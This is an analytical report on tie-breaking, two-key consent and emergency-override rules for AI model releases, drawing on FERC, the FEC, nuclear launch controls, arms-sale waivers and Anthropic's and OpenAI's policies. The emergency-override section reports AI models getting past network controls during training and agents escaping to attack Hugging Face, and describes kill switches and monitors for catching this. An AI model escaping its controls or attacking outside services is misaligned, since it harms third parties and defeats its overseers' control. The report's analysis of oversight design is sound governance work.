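If the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) splits two against two or lacks a quorum, a proposed rate change can take effect without its approval. Congress kept that default in 2018 but made the law treat FERC's inaction as an order accepting the change, so opponents can challenge it in court. Each commissioner must also file a written statement of her views.

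The first test concerned PJM, which runs the electricity grid in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to supply electricity three years later. A price rule raises some low bids to stop participants from artificially pushing down the auction price. In December 2019 FERC voted two to one to extend this rule to most state-subsidized plants. PJM came to think that the extended rule made consumers pay for plants they didn't need, and on 30 July 2021 it proposed a much narrower one.

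FERC then had four commissioners, who split two to two. On 29 September 2021 its secretary announced that the narrower rule was in effect. Two votes were therefore enough to let PJM replace the broad rule, which FERC had imposed in 2019 by a vote of two to one.

The two supporters, one of them FERC's chair, explained their position in an 86-page joint statement, and the two opponents filed separate statements. Power producers and the utility commissions of Pennsylvania and Ohio sued. The producers argued that a deadlocked agency has no reasons of its own, so a court would have to find any such outcome arbitrary. Danly, one of the opponents, had made a similar point in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*, writing that nothing in the 2018 law allowed individual statements to supply the agency's reasoning.

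In the Third Circuit's *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the judges rejected this argument because it would let anyone who sued cancel a rate change that followed a tie. They held that courts should review the outcome as leniently as an order backed by a majority, and should read all four statements as part of the record. They found that the supporters' reasons were rational and had enough evidence, so PJM's rule survived. Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) calls the court's approach "very reasonable".

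The court's test favours the side that wins by default. The court asked only whether the supporters' position was reasonable, so the opponents could not win just by having better arguments. The court also did not decide whether a rate change could constitutionally take effect without a quorum, when a single commissioner's views might be treated as the whole agency's.

### The Federal Election Commission

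The Federal Election Commission has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty, make a rule or issue formal advice. Enforcement therefore needs approval, but for campaigns this works like a veto rule, because they can carry on unless four commissioners agree to act against them.

The FEC's design is meant to stop either party from using the agency against the other. How often it produces deadlock depends on whether one counts votes or whole cases. The Washington Times (2012) and a report by a former Democratic appointee, quoted by Election Law Blog, counted deadlocked enforcement votes. In *Supplemental Responses*, Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor gave Congress figures for whole cases that the FEC had discussed in closed meetings.

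| Period | What is counted | Deadlocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years to 2007 | Enforcement votes | 1% | The Washington Times |
| Next four years | Enforcement votes | More than 13% | The Washington Times |
| 2006 | Enforcement votes | Less than 5% | Election Law Blog |
| A decade later | Enforcement votes | More than 30% | Election Law Blog |
| April 2019 to April 2023 | Cases with at least one split vote | 64% (289 of 451) | Cooksey and colleagues |
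| April 2019 to April 2023 | Cases split on every vote except the one to close the file | 14% (64 of 451) | Cooksey and colleagues |

The three commissioners point out that the 64% figure overstates the problem, because members often propose motions they know will fail to put their preference on record. The figures also leave out 168 cases that the FEC settled without a meeting. Including them lowers the two rates to 46.7% and 10.3%. A company measuring its own committee's deadlocks should count the releases that a tie decided rather than tied motions, since the committee may still reach an agreement after a tied vote.

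People also disagree about why the commissioners split. Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023) reports that the Democratic congressman Joe Morelle told a 2023 hearing that FEC staff had found reason to believe the law was broken in 26 of 56 matters involving Donald Trump, and that Republican commissioners had voted down all 26. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, and David Keating reply in the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* that most ties come from disagreement about what the law means, and that Republican commissioners have often let Democrats off too. Two former commissioners on the other side of the debate partly agree, having told congressional leaders that Republican commissioners "largely refuse to enforce the law against anybody", according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop. A group that wants less enforcement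 can benefit from a tie even if it doesn't favour its own party.

Courts have strengthened the position of FEC commissioners who block enforcement. When the commission splits, courts treat those commissioners' views as the agency's reasons and defer to them. Ellen Weintraub, then a Democratic commissioner, criticised this "deadlock deference" in *Opportunities Before the D.C. Circuit in the New Models Case* (2022). She wrote that complainants cannot win if the blocking commissioners say they were using their discretion over which cases to pursue.

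The FEC currently has too few members to vote on enforcement cases. It lost its quorum of four when a commissioner resigned at the end of April 2025, and since October 2025 it has had two members, both Democrats. In the year before it lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). It has not voted to resolve any case since losing its quorum, and its backlog doubled in a year, from 154 to 307. In 95 cases, the five-year limit is approaching, after which the FEC can no longer seek penalties in court, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays press reports from December 2026.

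The FEC's lack of a quorum has left careful people without guidance and, according to former FEC lawyer Adav Noti, led to "more boundary-pushing" from others. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked in April whether she could spend campaign money on childcare while she voted. The FEC replied that it couldn't issue an opinion, which left her in what she called a "gray area".

*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on a party-line vote on 1 December 2026. The full Senate had not yet voted on them. If it confirms both, the FEC will have exactly four members. Decisions need four votes regardless of vacancies, so any one member will be able to block them.

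### Ways to break or prevent a tie

**Odd membership.** Campaign-finance reformers have long asked Congress for a five-member Federal Election Commission (FEC). Smith and Keating object that the president's party would then control enforcement. They note that two of the reformers, Noti and Trevor Potter, wrote in 2025 that Congress should leave the FEC without a quorum because they feared how President Trump would use a working commission. An odd number favours whoever appoints the last member. It also no longer prevents ties once one member is missing, as the ties at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) show.

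**Giving the chair a casting vote** favours the chair's side, and so whoever picks the chair. At FERC in 2021 it would not have changed the result, since the chair supported PJM's proposal, but FERC would have made an actual decision. The rule has to name a deputy in case the chair is recused.

**Alternates.** An alternate can sit for a member who is recused or whose seat is vacant. If management chooses the alternate after learning how the others will vote, it can decide the result. The company should name alternates in advance, in a fixed order, and give them the same files as the members. Alternates can't break a tie when a full committee of four splits evenly.

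An arbiter from outside the company, such as a retired judge or a safety researcher, could settle ties. This favours neither side if both accepted her before the dispute, but an arbiter who depends on management for reappointment may lean towards release. She also needs time to read the evidence. Under a veto rule, the company has to pause the veto deadline while she reads it, or the release will go ahead before she answers.

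Sending a tied case to the full board favours the outcome most directors already prefer. Directors who are also responsible for the company's revenue will probably be more willing than the committee to release a model.

If directors must give written reasons, a tie still goes to the side that prefers the default, but that side has to defend its position. Under a veto rule, two directors who declined to object would have to explain why they thought the model was safe enough. FERC's commissioners have reason to write carefully because a court can read their explanations and overturn the outcome. A company's directors would have less reason to do so unless the full board, an outside auditor or the public read what they wrote.

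### A four-member safety committee with one member recused

Suppose a committee has four members and needs three votes to approve a release or object to it. One member is recused because her company will be an early customer. The result depends on whether the committee still needs three votes or only a majority of the remaining three members.

| Votes for release and for a hold | Three votes needed: approval rule | Three votes needed: veto rule | Two votes needed: either rule |
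|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Release | Release | Release |
| 2–1 | Hold | Release | Release |
| 1–2 | Hold | Release | Hold |
| 0–3 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

If a recusal leaves three members and the threshold stays at three, the default becomes harder to overturn. One member can hold the model under an approval rule, or get it released under a veto rule, even if the other two disagree. If the threshold drops to two, both rules give the same result whenever all three vote.

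Under the lower threshold, two directors could release a model that the full committee would have held on a tie. Members also have a reason to fight over recusals, because if the four would have split evenly, recusing one gives the other side a 2–1 majority. Management should not decide who is recused. Members could declare their conflicts before they see the file, and a lawyer who doesn't report to management could rule on doubtful cases.

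Appointing an alternate is the best remedy for an absence because it fills the empty seat without lowering the threshold. If the other members vote 2–1 for release, the alternate's vote either approves the release 3–1 or ties it 2–2. A casting vote would let the chair break the tie, while referral would send the decision to the full board. A company that worries more about mistakenly releasing a model than about mistakenly withholding one could use an approval rule, deny the chair a casting vote and withhold the model unless a higher body approves it.

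Even with these measures, if the quorum is three and no alternate is available, any of the remaining members can prevent a vote by staying away. To prevent this, the rule could count towards the quorum every member who received proper notice and isn't recused, whether or not she attends. Two members who agree could then decide, provided the threshold had also dropped to two.

A fifth permanent member would not rule out ties, because one recusal would leave four voters. OpenAI's committee probably has five members, so it could tie if one recused themselves.

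## Two-key consent between the chief executive and the safety committee

*Two-key consent* requires two named parties to each agree before an act can take place, whereas the rules so far leave the decision to one body. For an AI release, the parties would usually be the chief executive and the safety committee. The model isn't released if either of them refuses or doesn't answer, so two-key consent is an approval rule with two approvers.

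### What the chief executive's key adds

Two-key consent is no stricter than an ordinary approval rule if the chief executive proposes every release and the committee approves or refuses it. The chief executive wouldn't propose a release she opposed, so even without requiring her signature, a model goes out only if both want it to.

The chief executive's signature matters when someone else, such as the head of a product division, proposes the release. It can also matter when she proposes the release herself, if time passes before the launch. For example, she might propose a release on 1 March, the committee might approve it on 14 March, and staff might find a flaw on 20 March. If her signature is due on launch day, she has to decide again.

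The chief executive's signature is most useful when it carries a separate duty. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must each certify its financial reports, and knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. An AI company's chief executive could similarly certify that the committee has received every relevant test result and that the model being released is the one it reviewed. The committee can't easily check either point, because most of its evidence comes from people who work for the chief executive. To sign safely, she would have to question those people herself.

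### The two-person rule and the Minuteman missiles

The idea of two keys comes from the control of nuclear weapons. The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must understand the work well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

The Air Force applied the same principle to launching its Minuteman missiles. Two officers in an underground launch centre had to turn their keys together, and the keys were too far apart for one person to turn both. This stopped an officer from launching alone, but the officers didn't decide whether a launch was wise. They checked that the order was genuine and then carried it out. A safety committee has to judge whether the release itself is wise, and requiring two approvals doesn't ensure that it does.

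Another control links the five launch centres that share a squadron of 50 missiles. According to former launch officers, a launch command from one centre counts as a single vote, and votes from two centres launch the missiles without further delay. One vote alone starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless any other centre stops the launch first.

Within a centre, both officers must act to start a launch, which is an approval rule. Between centres, a launch that one crew has started goes ahead unless another crew objects, which is a veto rule. The likely reason for the veto rule is that an attack might destroy four of the five centres, and the surviving crew would still have to be able to retaliate. An AI company rarely has to release a model while its reviewers are unreachable. If it gives the chief executive and the committee a key each, it doesn't need to let either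 one start a countdown to release that only the other can stop.

### When two keys are worth having

Two keys protect better than one only if their holders can reach different conclusions and act on them.

The chief executive and the safety committee need separate sources of information, because an error in a shared file can mislead them both. Each extra reviewer also increases the number of releases held back by mistake, as the earlier comparison of one and two reviewers showed, so requiring a second approval that adds no new evidence may do more harm than good. The committee could have its own analyst or commission its own tests, while the chief executive could hear directly from the engineers who built the safeguards.

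Neither key holder should be able to replace or pay the other. A safety officer who works for the chief executive can refuse a release, but she does so knowing that her employer wants it. Likewise, if the committee sets the chief executive's bonus, the chief executive may sign a certificate she has doubts about because the committee has already approved the model.

The chief executive and the committee must also each be able to stop the release alone by withholding consent. A company's detailed rules can take this power away from the committee. If the chief executive breaks ties between herself and the committee, she can approve the release alone. If the committee's silence counts as consent after ten days, she can also do so whenever the committee stays silent for that long.

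### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure resembles two-key consent, but managers hold both of the keys normally used. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff wrote a report arguing that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, or that its safeguards were good enough. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they made the "ultimate determination" and decided any questions about deployment.

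If they decided to go ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". Neither body had to agree, although the board could presumably have overruled the chief executive, as company boards generally can.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, kept the same two decision-makers but changed what they approve. Staff now write Risk Reports, which cover all of the company's public models and some internal ones. The two executives approve each report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on "any downstream deployment or development plans". Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, has the same procedure.

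| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two executives approve | A report on a model's capabilities or safeguards | A Risk Report on many models, and the plans that follow from it | As in 3.0 |
| When the board and Trust must hear of the decision | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after the executives approve the report | As in 3.0 |
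| When the board and Trust must approve | Never | When a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role | As in 3.0 |
| Who chooses outside reviewers | No formal selection rule for expert feedback | The company, after consulting the board and the Trust | The company, with the Trust's approval |

The executives' judgement also matters more than it did. Under version 2.2, they decided whether a model had met a written company standard. Anthropic explained in February that these standards had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which people can disagree about even when they have read the same evidence.

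Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If a report comes out in March and the company launches a much more capable model in June, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy doesn't require that analysis to go through the approval procedure for Risk Reports. The only express consent that covers the June launch is that of the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions. The policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant, and the officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret it.

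### What the board and the Trust can block

The board and the Trust must also both explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation. This applies when Anthropic's decision to go ahead gives "a major role" to the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. If the Trust refuses or never answers, the company can't go ahead on that basis.

This is a real approval rule, an exception to the Trust's general lack of say over models. But the policy doesn't leave it to the board or the Trust to decide whether the argument played a major or minor role, so that decision probably falls to the executives who want to go ahead. They could rely on the comparison with competitors, call its role minor and approve the report themselves. Letting the Trust decide when its approval is necessary would close this gap.

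The Trust approves the company's choice of outside reviewers and can require a review of any Risk Report. The company asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but a launch doesn't have to wait for their comments. Outside review is compulsory if a report covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide alone that the omissions are serious enough to require a review.

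### Anthropic's keys against the three conditions

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have largely the same information because they receive the same report with the same feedback. The officer also hears from employees who suspect a breach of the policy, which could reveal something the report left out. Version 3.0 of the policy required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report, but version 3.4 only requires the company to solicit comprehensive internal feedback. Still, at least 200 employees see the full report, so the executives can't easily hide a weak argument.

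It is harder to tell whether the officer can refuse without risking their job or pay. The officer is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them or who sets their pay. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder has more standing than an ordinary employee. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters once the company's shares are on the market, and each continuing founder has one vote in deciding how to use it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could perhaps remove a co-founder from the post, but he could not take away that founder's vote.

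A co-founder also shares the chief executive's financial interest in a successful launch. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Amodei and 242 million for Kaplan at the end of September 2026. The policy bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in Anthropic, or a family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there, but it doesn't apply these restrictions to the officer, whose consent matters more than a reviewer's comments.

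The policy has no explicit rule for disagreement between the two executives. Since they make the determination together, the natural reading is that both must agree and either can hold back the model. The officer's separate duty to approve deployment decisions supports this reading. But a chief executive under pressure could claim the final word on a disputed launch, and the text doesn't clearly rule that out.

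The Trust does better on independence. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how it was set up to hold special shares that let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Its trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management, according to Anthropic (2026). They choose their own successors, so the chief executive can't replace them. The Trust can't dismiss him directly either, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), though replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch.

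The board's consent is less independent than the Trust's. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the board had seven seats in October 2026, one of them vacant. The Trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties. If the board split three to three over a report that relied on the comparison with competitors, he could cast the deciding vote for a report he had already approved. The Trust would then be the only body outside management still able to refuse consent. The company may change these terms when it sells shares to the public.

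Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are directors elected by the Trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the committee's members but does not mention any power over releases, and the July policy gives the committee no role in them. If releases required the committee's consent, it would deadlock whenever its two members disagreed.

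Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, based on the company's share-sale filing. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Before that filing, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders override the Trust, and presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contains such a provision. The appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee in July 2026 fits Mowshowitz's description. An economist can judge whether a company has argued its case honestly, but would need expert help to find a flaw in a test for biological weapons. The power to demand an outside review gives the trustees a way to get that help.

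So the party best placed to hold a key at Anthropic has one only in unusual cases. Two managers decide ordinary cases, and the protection depends on how willing one of them is to refuse the other.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI tried something closer to two-key consent between companies. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built products on its models. The companies set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both, to review and approve OpenAI's most capable models before release. Neither company could dismiss the other's staff, and each had engineers who could test a model, but OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft's money and computers.

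In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. It later confirmed that some Bing tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

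According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman told OpenAI's own directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman later told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he told her he hadn't said that.

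Toner and Murati were both involved in the events that led to Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, so the account may favour their side. It also doesn't establish whether Altman misled anyone or misunderstood what the joint board had done. Either way, a director shouldn't have had to investigate. If the joint board had kept a list of its approvals that OpenAI's directors could read, Toner could have checked the claim during the meeting.

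The disputes suggest that a record of consent must name the features it covers, because approving a model doesn't settle whether the company may add a feature to it. The India test shows that the record must also name the users, because a team may not consider a small trial a release. Someone outside the team that wants to launch must also record which models need no review, and why.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. The decision procedure in OpenAI's April 2025 framework doesn't include it, but neither company appears to have announced that the board has closed. It therefore can't be relied on as a current check on releases.

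Even a perfect record wouldn't have stopped the India test unless someone had to check the record first. A Minuteman crew can't launch without both keys because the keys are part of the launch mechanism. The requirement to get the joint board's approval was only a promise, and Microsoft had the model, so it could run the test without approval. A company can make consent part of the release mechanism by programming its release system to reject any model that lacks two digital signatures, each tied to the exact version under review.

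Developers already know how to build such controls. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to protect its model weights by requiring any employee who wants access to have a hardware security device, a stated reason and another employee's approval. A release system could use the same method, with the committee's secretary holding one of the signing devices.

### Model wording for a two-key clause

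The clause below requires the chief executive and the safety committee to both agree to a release, and lets either one hold it. It treats each expansion of access as a new release, so approval for 50 testers doesn't cover a later public release. Consent lapses after 30 days because the evidence behind it ages. A company would need to add its own provisions on emergencies and appeals.

1. **Consent.** No one may release a model unless the chief executive and the safety committee have each consented to that release in writing. Each of the following is a separate release: giving access to people outside the company, widening that access, adding a tool or feature that materially changes what the model can do, and publishing the model's weights.
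2. **Hold.** Either party may hold a release by refusing consent, by withdrawing it before the release takes place, or by not answering. Silence is never consent. Neither party has to prove that the model is dangerous.
3. **Certificate.** By consenting, the chief executive personally certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the committee has received all relevant test results, that the model for release is the version the committee reviewed, and that she knows of no safety objection that the committee has not seen.
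4. **Scope.** Each consent must state the version of the model, its tools and features, the permitted users and any conditions. It lapses after 30 days if the release has not taken place, or as soon as any of these details changes.
5. **Record.** The committee's secretary keeps a register of every consent, refusal and withdrawal, and of every decision that a change needs no consent, with the reasons. All directors may read it. The release system must reject any model for which the register does not show both consents.
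6. **Independence.** The chief executive may not sit on the committee, choose or remove its members, or set their pay or the budget for their staff. The committee may not set the chief executive's pay. No person may give both consents. If the chief executive is absent, only a deputy whom the full board named in advance may consent in her place.

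## Emergency overrides

The two-key clause has no provision for emergencies, when waiting for two signatures could cause harm. An *emergency override* lets someone act without the normal review in defined urgent cases. The term can refer to the power to release a model that the committee hasn't reviewed or the power to stop a model without asking the committee first.

### Releasing and stopping without review

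A company that wrongly stops a model can usually switch it back on. The Chinese news site ITHome reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network controls on 20 September 2026. The halt delayed OpenAI's work, but the company kept the models. A wrong release may be impossible to undo, because others may have copied the weights or already used the model in an attack.

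Suppose that stopping a model costs $10 million a day, that checking a suspicion takes two days, and that a dangerous model could do $1 billion of harm in those two days. Stopping it is worth the cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2% ($20 million ÷ $1 billion). Many people should therefore be able to order a stop on weak evidence. An emergency release, by contrast, gains only a few days' use of the model, and whoever orders it knows less than the committee would after a review.

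OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, lets a researcher or an automated monitor cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds. Each job has an identification number and needs permission to use a model. The software running the model checks that permission whenever the job requests output, and the researcher or monitor stops the job by withdrawing it. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

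Stopping a model quickly also depends on someone noticing the problem. In July, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened in July, and the monitors may be slower to catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

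### When hospitals and security teams depend on the model

The main objection to making an emergency stop easy to order is that withdrawing a model can also do harm. Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent scans, and the developer switches it off at 3 a.m. Staff go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed waits four hours, which restoring the model the next day can't undo. A security team could lose its main tool in the middle of an attack. The shutdown of Mythos 5 in June left Anthropic's trusted partners without a defensive tool for at least two weeks.

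Some mistaken emergency stops do harm that can't be undone, for example to a hospital that relies on the model. But requiring the committee's approval first would leave a dangerous model running while the members arranged to meet, and that could harm the hospital too. A better response is to limit what each stop shuts off. The developer could return customers to the previous version, disable one tool or refuse new customers. It could also agree on a backup in advance with customers whose work is critical. These measures don't help if every version has the same flaw, and the developer then has to weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of leaving it running.

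Before release, no customer depends on the model, so any reviewer or senior engineer could have the power to stop it. After release, a smaller group of on-call staff should choose the least disruptive measure that contains the danger. If the control software crashes, refusing all requests is a sensible default for a research model, but a public product that did this would cut off every hospital using it. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI uses separate systems to take down public models.

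### The arms-sales waiver of May 2019

US law on large arms sales shows how an override can weaken a notify-and-wait rule. The government must notify Congress before selling countries such as Saudi Arabia major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, or other defence equipment worth $50 million or more. This starts a 30-day review, according to the Arms Control Association. The sale can then go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to block a sale. The president can also waive the review period by certifying that an emergency requires the sale.

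The State Department customarily consults senior members of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, and it usually waits if one of them objects. These informal objections have no time limit, so the custom resembles an approval rule.

On 24 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the emergency power for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had been blocking 15 of them, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General (2020). The package included precision-guided munitions, anti-tank missiles and support for fighter jets (Congressional Research Service). Pompeo cited the threat from Iran and its support for rebels in Yemen.

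Six of the transfers had faced informal objections for more than a year. The department could have given formal notice of them at any time and waited 30 days, which makes the claimed urgency hard to accept. The waiver's main effect was probably to bypass the informal objections, since Congress would probably have failed to block the sales formally even without it. Congress passed resolutions against the sales that summer, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

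The inspector general found that the waiver met the law's requirements. But the law lets the secretary decide what counts as an emergency, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports, so this finding is little evidence that there was one. The inspector general also found that the department hadn't fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the precision-guided munitions, a question that a normal review might have raised. JURIST's *US State Department did not evaluate civilian risk* (2020) says that the unredacted report cast doubt on the emergency. The public version left out how much of the weaponry had been transferred (CNN, 2020), which was some of the best evidence of how urgent the sales had been.

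The findings also came too late to have much effect. Investigators worked from October to December 2019, Trump fired the inspector general in May 2020, and the report came out that August, almost 15 months after the waiver. A letter to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) complained that the State Department had insisted on redactions in the posted version, "a distinct departure from normal practice".

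The department could also avoid congressional review without declaring an emergency. Between January 2017 and late 2019, it approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that were too small to require notice, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, according to Axios' *IG report* (2020). They averaged under $3 million each, but together they were worth more than the emergency package. Defense Daily reports that some contained components for the munitions that members of Congress were blocking. An AI company could repeat this mistake by writing a strict emergency clause but defining minor updates loosely.

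### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

The FDA's emergency power has a clearer standard, and the agency can reverse its decisions. Once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it, the FDA can authorise an unapproved use of a drug on much weaker evidence than normal approval requires. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the drug may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative.

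On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19 who couldn't join a clinical trial. The agency relied largely on laboratory results and reports about small groups of patients. The authorisation covered only drugs from the national stockpile, and hospitals had to report serious side effects. On 24 April, the agency warned that the drug could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

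On 5 June, researchers running RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in Britain, announced that 25.7% of patients given the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of patients given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result was strong evidence against a meaningful benefit. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days.

The FDA could act quickly because the authorisation depended on a stated belief about the drug, and the trial had undermined that belief. But the decisive evidence came from a foreign trial that the authorisation hadn't required. A developer that releases a model in an emergency should plan from the start how it will find out whether the decision was right.

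Revocation couldn't help patients who had already taken the drug, and doctors could still prescribe it because the FDA had long ago approved it for malaria and lupus.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

AI developers' published rules contain few emergency overrides in the strict sense. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "fast-track" clause for rapidly developing risks of severe harm, but it speeds up the Safety Advisory Group's review rather than skipping it. The nearest equivalents are clauses that change a developer's safety requirements in response to what its competitors do.

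OpenAI's clause applies if another developer "might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own safeguards for that kind of capability. It must judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Because the clause covers development as well as release, a rival's unreleased model could trigger it, though OpenAI mentioned only a rival's release when it announced the clause.

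The last condition is weak, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk is stronger, but several developers could satisfy it one after another. Once one dangerous model is available, each further model may add only a little risk, but five such additions could add up to a lot. The clause also has no expiry date, so OpenAI wouldn't have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

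OpenAI's clause doesn't say who decides whether the trigger has been met, so the decision would fall to the chief executive or a delegate, as it does for deployments. The Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models when it assesses safeguards, but neither it nor the board's safety committee has to agree to the decision. The 2025 memorandum with California may now require the committee's approval. Even on the narrow reading of the memorandum, the committee approves safety processes, and lowering the required safeguards looks like a change to those processes.

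Anthropic's February 2026 commitments make the company more cautious, rather than less, when a trigger is met. They concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. One trigger is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Another is strong evidence that all competitors with such models are "able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained".

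| What Anthropic concludes about competitors | Its commitment under these clauses |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All that have one, or soon will, can show that the risk is contained | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
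| At least one of them can't show this | No commitment to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

Under a third trigger, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it needn't delay a release to do so.

The policy therefore favours going ahead when Anthropic is unsure which situation it is in. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its "best judgment". The policy doesn't specify whose judgement, although the Responsible Scaling Officer is generally responsible for interpreting it. Neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to agree that a trigger is unmet. They would probably have a say in the third row, because they have power over Risk Reports that rely on a comparison with competitors.

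Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defends the change partly by arguing that one company can't provide some safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". This is a reasonable argument against promising such safeguards unconditionally, but it doesn't explain why the executives should decide whether competitors are careless enough that Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay.

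A rival's launch also rarely creates an emergency, because the committee can still meet. The company may lose customers if it waits a week, but safety reviews are supposed to withstand that commercial pressure. The strongest case for an exception is when a rival's model gives attackers a new ability and defenders quickly need a comparable model. Even then, the company could give early access to selected security teams instead of releasing the model to everyone.

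OpenAI's Charter contains a very different competitor clause. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that this promise still stands and explain how it would carry it out. RBC-Ukraine reported that in November 2026 OpenAI also proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing shared capability thresholds, so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. If rivals respected such thresholds, OpenAI would have less reason to keep its 2025 clause.

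### The parts of a sound clause

A company should write separate rules for the two powers. The time limits below are illustrative.

| | Emergency release | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Severe harm is under way or imminent, and the release would reduce it | Reasonable suspicion of severe harm |
| Who declares it | One named officer, or a named deputy | Any of several on-call staff, or an automated monitor |
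| Notice to the committee | Before release if a member can be reached, otherwise immediately after | Immediately after |
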